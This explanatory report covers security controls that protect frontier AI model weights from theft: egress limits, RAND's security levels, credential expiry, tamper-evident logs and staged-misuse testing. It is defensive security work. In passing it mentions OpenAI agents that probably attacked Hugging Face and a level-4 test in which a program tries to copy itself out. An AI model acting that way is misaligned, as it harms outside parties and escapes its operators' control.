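Anthropic introduced output limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", where egress means data leaving a secure environment. They were among more than 100 security measures. Most of these followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic considered the output limits more specific to weights because they take advantage of the weights' size.

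The controls restrict the rate at which data can leave, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is removing weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also found that introducing the limits helped its detection and response more generally, because it had to work out what data was leaving and why.

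Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 again lists the egress controls, which it says make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Two other measures make stolen credentials less useful:

- Accounts with special privileges in the cloud have to log in again every hour. At 1 gigabit per second, an hour is enough to move 450 gigabytes, so this measure achieves much more when the connection is slow.
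- Anthropic's systems reject requests for sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. A thief therefore has to work through an approved network, where egress limits can slow the copying.

Neither the announcement nor the report's account of weight security gives the actual limits or the time Anthropic needs to detect a breach. Publishing the limits might help a thief plan around them, but without these numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate whether it would detect a breach in time to stop the weights from leaving.

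According to the February report, the protections also aren't meant to withstand attacks by governments with advanced capabilities or by "sophisticated insiders". It defines the latter as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition appears to include most employees with credentials for the weights. Egress limits may slow these insiders too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections would stop them.

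### Do output limits work, and what do they cost?

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely restrict legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind.

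Researchers often need to study the weights closely but may not need to take much data away, since a table of test results is tiny compared with the model. A gigabyte a month may be plenty for this work, though RAND thinks developers would need better tools to keep researchers from accidentally using up their quotas. Existing software is a bigger obstacle. RAND notes that popular programs for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so developers would have to adapt them or run them on an isolated network.

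Serving customers is harder to reconcile with a strict limit. At RAND's fourth level, a site with one terabyte of weights could send out 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes (roughly 300 words) per second. If each customer receives ten words per second, the site can serve 30 customers at once, far too few for a data centre. The limit is more realistic if each server counts as a separate site, as RAND allows. But an intruder who controlled 20 servers could then remove one terabyte in a year, the size of the entire model.

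Developers also have legitimate reasons to copy all the weights quickly, for example when they open a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. This exception is probably necessary, but it leaves a fast way to take the weights out, so the credentials of those who can allow such copies need particularly close monitoring.

Output limits work because weights are large, and RAND warns that the limits may stop being practical if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a thief could remove a 10-gigabyte model in six days.

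Anthropic has since run a large commercial service with its egress controls in place, so some limits are clearly compatible with normal business. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of how disruptive limits would be. But Anthropic hasn't published its limits, so they may be far looser than the ones the experts were arguing about.

Complete isolation would probably reduce productivity more. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, according to an update, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap gives no results for the loss of productivity, the figure that would help most to settle this side of the dispute.

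The October update also describes a possible way to protect outputs that a developer can't slow down. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. Its stated aim is to protect the integrity of the outputs, but such a check might also reveal stolen data in traffic that should contain only a model's answers. The roadmap doesn't report testing the prototype for that use.

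### Detecting the theft too late

A developer that detects a theft late can still revoke the credential, warn others and look for the culprit. It can also use records of outgoing data to work out how much the thief could have taken. If only 5 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model left the network, the thief probably doesn't have a usable copy. RAND considers it unclear whether even 1 percent of the weights is useful, though it cautions that this could change. If 300 gigabytes left, the developer should assume that someone else can now run the model.

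## What do standards and AI developers require, and how can it be tested?

The main guidance on protecting model weights recommends both periodic audits and continuous monitoring, but it sets no deadline for noticing credential misuse. AI developers have also committed to both, though they publish little about how well either works. A developer can measure this by staging misuse and recording how often and how soon its staff recognise it.

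### RAND's security levels as a schedule of checks

RAND's five security levels are meant to stop increasingly capable attackers, and each level includes everything from the levels below it. The table sorts the measures most relevant to credentials by whether they run continuously or periodically. Several of the intervals are only examples.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Continuous | Periodic |
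|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when | A security review at least once a year |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | A log of all sensitive interactions that nobody can edit | Regular searches for untracked copies of the weights, unless the system prevents copying |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Automatic detection of anomalies, with people reviewing a sample of the traffic | Hourly sweeps for intruders, monthly sweeps for devices, staff screening every six months |
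| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected by hardware, and an alert on any behaviour not already understood | Occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who uses the system | Close inspection of devices, for example weekly |

The log at level 2 covers reads of the weights, as well as access to code that can reach them and to settings that protect them, which RAND also counts as sensitive. An intruder with a stolen password may change a setting before reading the weights, so that change could be the earliest trace of the intrusion.

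Level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At level 3, a program checks for signs such as a jump in outgoing data or an unusually long connection, and people read a sample of the traffic. If reviewers read a random 5 percent of sessions and always recognise misuse, they have a 5 percent chance of catching a thief who needs one session and a 64 percent chance of catching one who needs 20. RAND also allows reviewers to choose which sessions to read, which would improve these odds if the thief's sessions look odd.

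At level 4, the developer lists the few things that normally happen and anything else raises an alert, which is the reverse of how most detection rules work. Someone then works out whether the event was a breach or a new legitimate use, which is added to the list. This could catch kinds of misuse that nobody thought of in advance, but only where normal use is narrow, as on a server that only answers customers' questions. It is poorly suited to a research cluster where staff try something new every week, and RAND accepts that a developer may not manage this for all its systems. An engineer who steals through an ordinary kind of request still raises no alert.

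Level 4 also requires that any change to the code used to access the weights stay open for review for at least 24 hours. Otherwise, an intruder who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight. The wait postpones the harm until reviewers are awake, though it doesn't speed up detection.

Colleagues can notice trouble between staff screenings, which happen only every six months. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Level 3 therefore includes training staff to report what they see. Tips also brought a large share of frauds to light.

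All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. Nobody measured how long misuse went unnoticed at each level, or compared hourly sweeps with daily ones. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

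The experts also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones matter most. The schedule is therefore a reasonable checklist, but it doesn't show whether a monthly sweep is more or less useful than an anomaly detector.

### How often do the formal standards require checks?

NIST's general catalogue of security controls covers the same topics in three controls. AC-2 requires an organisation to monitor the use of accounts and review the accounts themselves. AU-6 requires it to review its logs for unusual activity, and CA-7 requires a strategy for continuous monitoring, including how often to monitor and how often to assess whether the controls work. In each case the organisation picks the interval, as it does for counting keys under PE-3, so a company can satisfy AU-6 whether it reads its logs daily or yearly.

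RAND sees the appeal of this flexibility, which lets organisations fit security to their own needs, but points out that they can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough. That may be fine when a company mostly risks its own money, but it is harder to accept when the theft of model weights could harm people outside the company.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more specific. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, its security measures include a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage, and a review at least every six months of the people and software with access. With reviews every six months, an improper permission would remain in place for an average of three months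 before the next review.

The code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. But the five days start when the company learns of the breach, so a company that takes a year to notice can still report on time.

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve at the time, but work on a standard for it has begun. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it is working with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The first revision of the standard focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. That is sensible for construction, but a team deciding how often to review its badge log needs guidance sooner.

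A later RAND report deals with a different secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, set out five similar levels for protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. Someone can pass on a technique in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data do much less to protect it and the levels depend more on watching people. Several of the measures would carry over to credentials for weights:

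- At level 3, software learns how each user and each program's account normally behaves, and flags large departures from that. Staff also make random spot checks of workspaces and devices, because digital monitoring doesn't fully capture physical habits.
- Also at level 3, someone regularly compares the list of people with approved access against the actual settings of both the computer systems and the doors. Livermore needed such a comparison for its badge permissions.
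- At level 4, employees with special privileges rotate jobs and have to take time off, so that a stand-in may notice what they were doing.

The last measure has some outside evidence behind it, since frauds in the ACFE survey were shorter in organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays. For the rest, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The participants had no data on detection times when they rated how feasible they thought each attack was and how well they thought each measure would work.

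### What developers have promised

AI developers use safety frameworks to set out the measures they plan to take, and system cards and risk reports to describe the measures they say they have taken. Outsiders need test results to judge whether those measures work, but developers rarely publish the results of security tests.

AI developers promise both methods in their frameworks. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 under a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that called for ongoing monitoring, traps for attackers and independent audits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lists continuous monitoring and regular outside audits among its security controls. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends higher levels, up to level 4, for more dangerous capabilities.

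AI Lab Watch, a blog that criticises AI companies' safety plans, reads the published policies in much the same way. It says the companies plan for only level 3 or 4 security for powerful AI, which it considers very inadequate, and argues that a company can't just switch to level 5 once it needs to. It also expects companies to break their current policies, but the published frameworks don't contain enough detail to check that prediction.

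A company that fully reached level 3 would have anomaly detection, sampled human review and all the sweeps in the table. But "aligned with level 3" could also describe a company that has most of these and reads its alerts only on weekdays. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is more concrete but still leaves out how long detection takes.

The best public evidence of how quickly developers notice problems still comes from incidents that went wrong. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Such incidents are unrepresentative because successful detections would mostly stay secret, but outsiders have little other evidence.

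### Comparing the log with the list

A developer gets more from audits and monitoring by comparing their records than by running them separately. Suppose it has approved 40 people and programs to read the weights. Every hour, a program does the following:

1. It copies the actual permissions from the weight store and finds that 43 identities can read the weights.
2. It compares them with the approved list. Three aren't on it: an engineer who has changed teams, an old test account, and an account that nobody recognises.
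3. It takes the last 30 days of logs and finds that 31 identities read the weights. Thirty of them are among the 43, and one isn't.
4. It lists the 13 identities that have permission but haven't used it.

The account in the third step that read the weights without current permission deserves attention first. It may have lost its permission during the month, which is easy to check. If it never had permission, someone bypassed the permission system, for example with a forged token. The test needs both the permission list and the access log, because the list would not reveal this intruder and the log would not reveal the unrecognised account until someone used it.

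An hourly copy of the permissions misses access that an intruder grants and removes between copies. The program therefore also needs a log of permission changes, and ideally it checks each read against the approved list as it happens.

The approved list is the weak point, because if managers approve every request without thinking, it will record whatever access people have accumulated and the comparison will show no problems. RAND suggests limits for level 3 that would keep the list short: at most 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. A security team can personally know 20 people and their jobs, which it couldn't do for 2,000.

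### Credentials that expire on their own

Much of an access review consists of removing permissions that people no longer need. Short-lived credentials remove some of these permissions without a reviewer, because they expire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a version from level 3 in which an administrator requests special access for a stated task, such as a repair with a ticket number. The system grants the access for a limited time, removes it automatically everywhere, and records its use. RAND similarly recommends that nobody have permanent access to the weights at level 3.

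As with key rotation, a thief who steals a credential at a random time can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is about 45 days if it lasts from one quarterly review to the next and four hours if it lasts eight hours. Expiry is still a weak defence against a prepared thief with a fast connection, but a much better one against a thief who finds an old key in a backup.

Credential expiry, like rotation, doesn't reveal a theft, but attempts to renew the credential may. A thief who needs access for five days has to renew an eight-hour credential about 14 times, and each request can fail if it requires touching the engineer's hardware key or citing a real ticket. But if the thief controls the engineer's laptop, the engineer may touch the key without knowing what they are approving.

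Short-lived credentials also leave less for an auditor to find. A stolen permanent key may remain on the list of active keys for months, whereas a token that lasted an hour is gone by the next review, so the developer has to keep a record of every credential it issued. It also has to protect the system that issues credentials at least as well as the weights, because an attacker who has the key for making tokens can make their own, as Storm-0558 did.

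Emergency accounts are an exception because they have to work when the normal login system is broken and nobody can approve a temporary credential. The usual compromise is to keep them permanent, seal them, and raise an alert on every use.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence that both methods depend on. To prevent this, RAND asks at level 2 for storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes. At level 4, the log goes through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only, to a separate isolated network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest write-once storage media.

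A hash chain makes tampering visible instead. A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length number, and a good one gives a completely different number if a single letter changes. The chain works as follows:

1. The system combines the first log entry with an agreed starting value and calculates their hash.
2. It combines that hash with the second entry and calculates a new hash.
3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on every entry so far.
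4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to somebody whom the log's administrators can't control.
5. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the chain and compares the result with the hash that was sent away.

In symbols, with e for the new entry, ‖ for joining two pieces of data together and H for the hash function:

h(new) = H(h(old) ‖ e)

A toy version shows why changing one log entry also changes the hashes after it. Each new "hash" is the last two digits of the sum of the gigabytes read and seven times the previous hash, starting from 1. Three reads of 2, 900 and 3 gigabytes give hashes of 9, 63 and 44. If a thief changes the 900 to 9, the hashes become 9, 72 and 7, and the last one no longer matches the 44 that the auditor has.

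The toy version is also easy to fool, because changing 900 to 0 gives 63 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

The fourth step is essential because an intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the chain will still look intact. Only a copy of an earlier hash stored elsewhere exposes the change. If the system sends a hash elsewhere once a day, the intruder can rewrite up to a day of history without leaving a mismatch. Sending one every minute adds almost no overhead and shortens that window to a minute.

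A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them, but the entries may have been false from the start, and events the system never recorded will be missing. Checking the chain is itself a periodic audit, so if nobody recalculates it until after an incident, any tampering will go unnoticed until then.

### When a log falls silent

An intruder can switch off a log instead of editing it. Whether an alarm for missing records is useful depends on how busy the log normally is. If a server produces ten entries an hour on average, at random times, it will have an hour with none by chance only 0.005 percent of the time, or about once in two and a half years, so an hour without entries is a good reason for an alarm. If it averages one entry an hour, more than a third of all hours will have no entries by chance.

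Few people should use a store of model weights, so it may be quiet for long periods, and a monitoring failure can look like normal inactivity. To distinguish the two, each machine sends a numbered message every minute, even when nothing has happened. If three messages in a row fail to arrive, the monitoring system raises an alarm. If message 4,017 follows message 4,012, somebody has to investigate the four missing messages.

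An intruder may be able to block the real entries while still sending the regular messages. The developer can check for this by periodically reading a dummy file in the weight store and confirming that an entry for the read appears. This also shows whether entries arrive on time, which the regular messages alone wouldn't.

### Who checks the administrators?

Administrators usually run the systems that would record their own misuse. Under the Australian guidance described earlier, the same custodian opens and audits the safes holding cryptographic material, which is convenient but could let the custodian hide a missing item. Terry Childs had so much control over San Francisco's network that an audit by his own team would have been close to worthless.

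The obvious remedy is to have people who can't grant access keep the logs and do the reviews, and to give administrators no power over the logs. At level 4, RAND goes further and recommends several monitoring systems that most employees can't see. It also recommends that staff know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official.

This separation may be hard to achieve in a small company, because the only people who understand the storage system well enough to review its logs are those who run it. An outside reviewer avoids the conflict but needs access to sensitive records and time to learn what normal work looks like. One workable arrangement is for an administrator from another team to explain each unusual entry while someone from security or internal audit decides whether the explanation is good enough.

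### Testing with staged misuse

RAND recommends several kinds of staged test, which avoid the problem that breach statistics omit undetected cases. At level 3, a skilled outside team gets employee credentials, the system's design and its code, and tries to reach the weights as an insider would. At level 4, a program inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself out and contact the internet. These tests mainly measure whether the theft succeeds, and RAND doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass mark for detection.

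A pass mark of 59 detections in 59 staged thefts would let a developer say with 95 percent confidence that it detects at least 95 percent of thefts of that kind. If the true chance of detecting each attempt is r, the chance of detecting all n attempts is rⁿ. With r = 0.95, that chance is 5.1 percent for 58 attempts and 4.8 percent for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that brings it below 5 percent.

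| Detection rate the developer wants to support | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the developer wants to allow one miss and still support 95 percent, it needs 93 trials. It has to decide this beforehand, because adding trials after a miss until the numbers look good enough gives a misleading result.

Test results apply only to the kind of misuse tested. Fifty-nine tests with a copied password from an unfamiliar computer don't show whether an engineer who misuses their own account would be detected. Running the same script 59 times also doesn't count as 59 trials, because a fixed rule that flags the first run will flag all the others. The testers have to vary the account, the hour, the speed of copying and the route, much as real thieves would.

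A test also needs a deadline for detection, such as the time a thief would take to copy the weights. The testers should record separately when the automatic alert fires and when a person recognizes the misuse, so the company can tell whether it needs better detection rules or more night-shift staff.

Developers can test audits in the same way by planting problems for the auditor to find, such as an account that nobody requested, a dummy file labelled as weights on the wrong server, or a key missing from its hook. At one planted account a month, 59 trials would take nearly five years, by which time the audit would have changed completely. At ten a month, the trials would take six months, but an auditor who keeps finding fake accounts will start to look harder than usual, so the test will overstate how well the audit normally works.

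The most useful test for comparing periodic audits with continuous monitoring would use the same planted misuse for both. Testers could create 60 improper accounts at random times over half a year, use half of them and leave the rest dormant, and record whether an alert or an audit detected each one first. After one method found an account, the company would have to leave it in place and not tell the people running the other method. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the two methods, and this test would provide one for a single company.

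A careless test could create a stray copy of the weights, which is what the company is trying to detect, so testers should copy a dummy file of the same size instead. A real intrusion may also happen during a test, and testing makes detection worse if analysts can close an alert by guessing that it is an exercise. They should therefore investigate each alert fully before anyone tells them whether it was a test.

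### Costs and objections

Staff are probably the largest cost. For level 3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 4,000 employees would need 200. For level 4, RAND recommends about 100 people or more, which is fewer than 200, so it evidently assumed a smaller company.

Reviews also slow down work. At level 3, researchers can't carry out a sensitive action until security staff have reviewed it, and RAND warns that the delay may be significant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to become a noticeable constraint at level 3 of their own scheme and to change how a company operates at levels 4 and 5. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular company.

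Staff privacy is a more serious objection than the budget, I think most employees would say, and it applies mainly to monitoring.

The insider-risk programme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe at level 4 monitors the people who carry badges, which an annual badge count does not do. It combines records of building entry, travel to high-risk places and unusual meetings with the content of employees' communications. Staff with access to the most sensitive secrets must also disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them. At level 5, they may have to live on site.

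Behavioural monitoring will also cast suspicion on innocent people. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of them each month. If the errors are independent, about 114 people will be flagged at least once in a year, and probably none of them will be thieves. Some will have changed projects, worked nights before a deadline or had a family emergency.

A company can reduce this intrusion by monitoring interactions with the weights instead of the whole workforce. Under RAND's suggested limits for level 3, at most 170 people would have any of the three kinds of special access, and the company could restrict detailed monitoring to what they do with the weights. RAND also advises telling employees about this monitoring, partly to deter theft. The company can do so without revealing which patterns raise an alert.

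Reading private messages could also discourage the reports that expose so much misuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want employees to be able to raise security concerns without fear of reprisal, starting at level 2. An employee who suspects a manager may not report the suspicion in a message that the manager's colleagues can read, so the company would need a reporting channel that it doesn't monitor.
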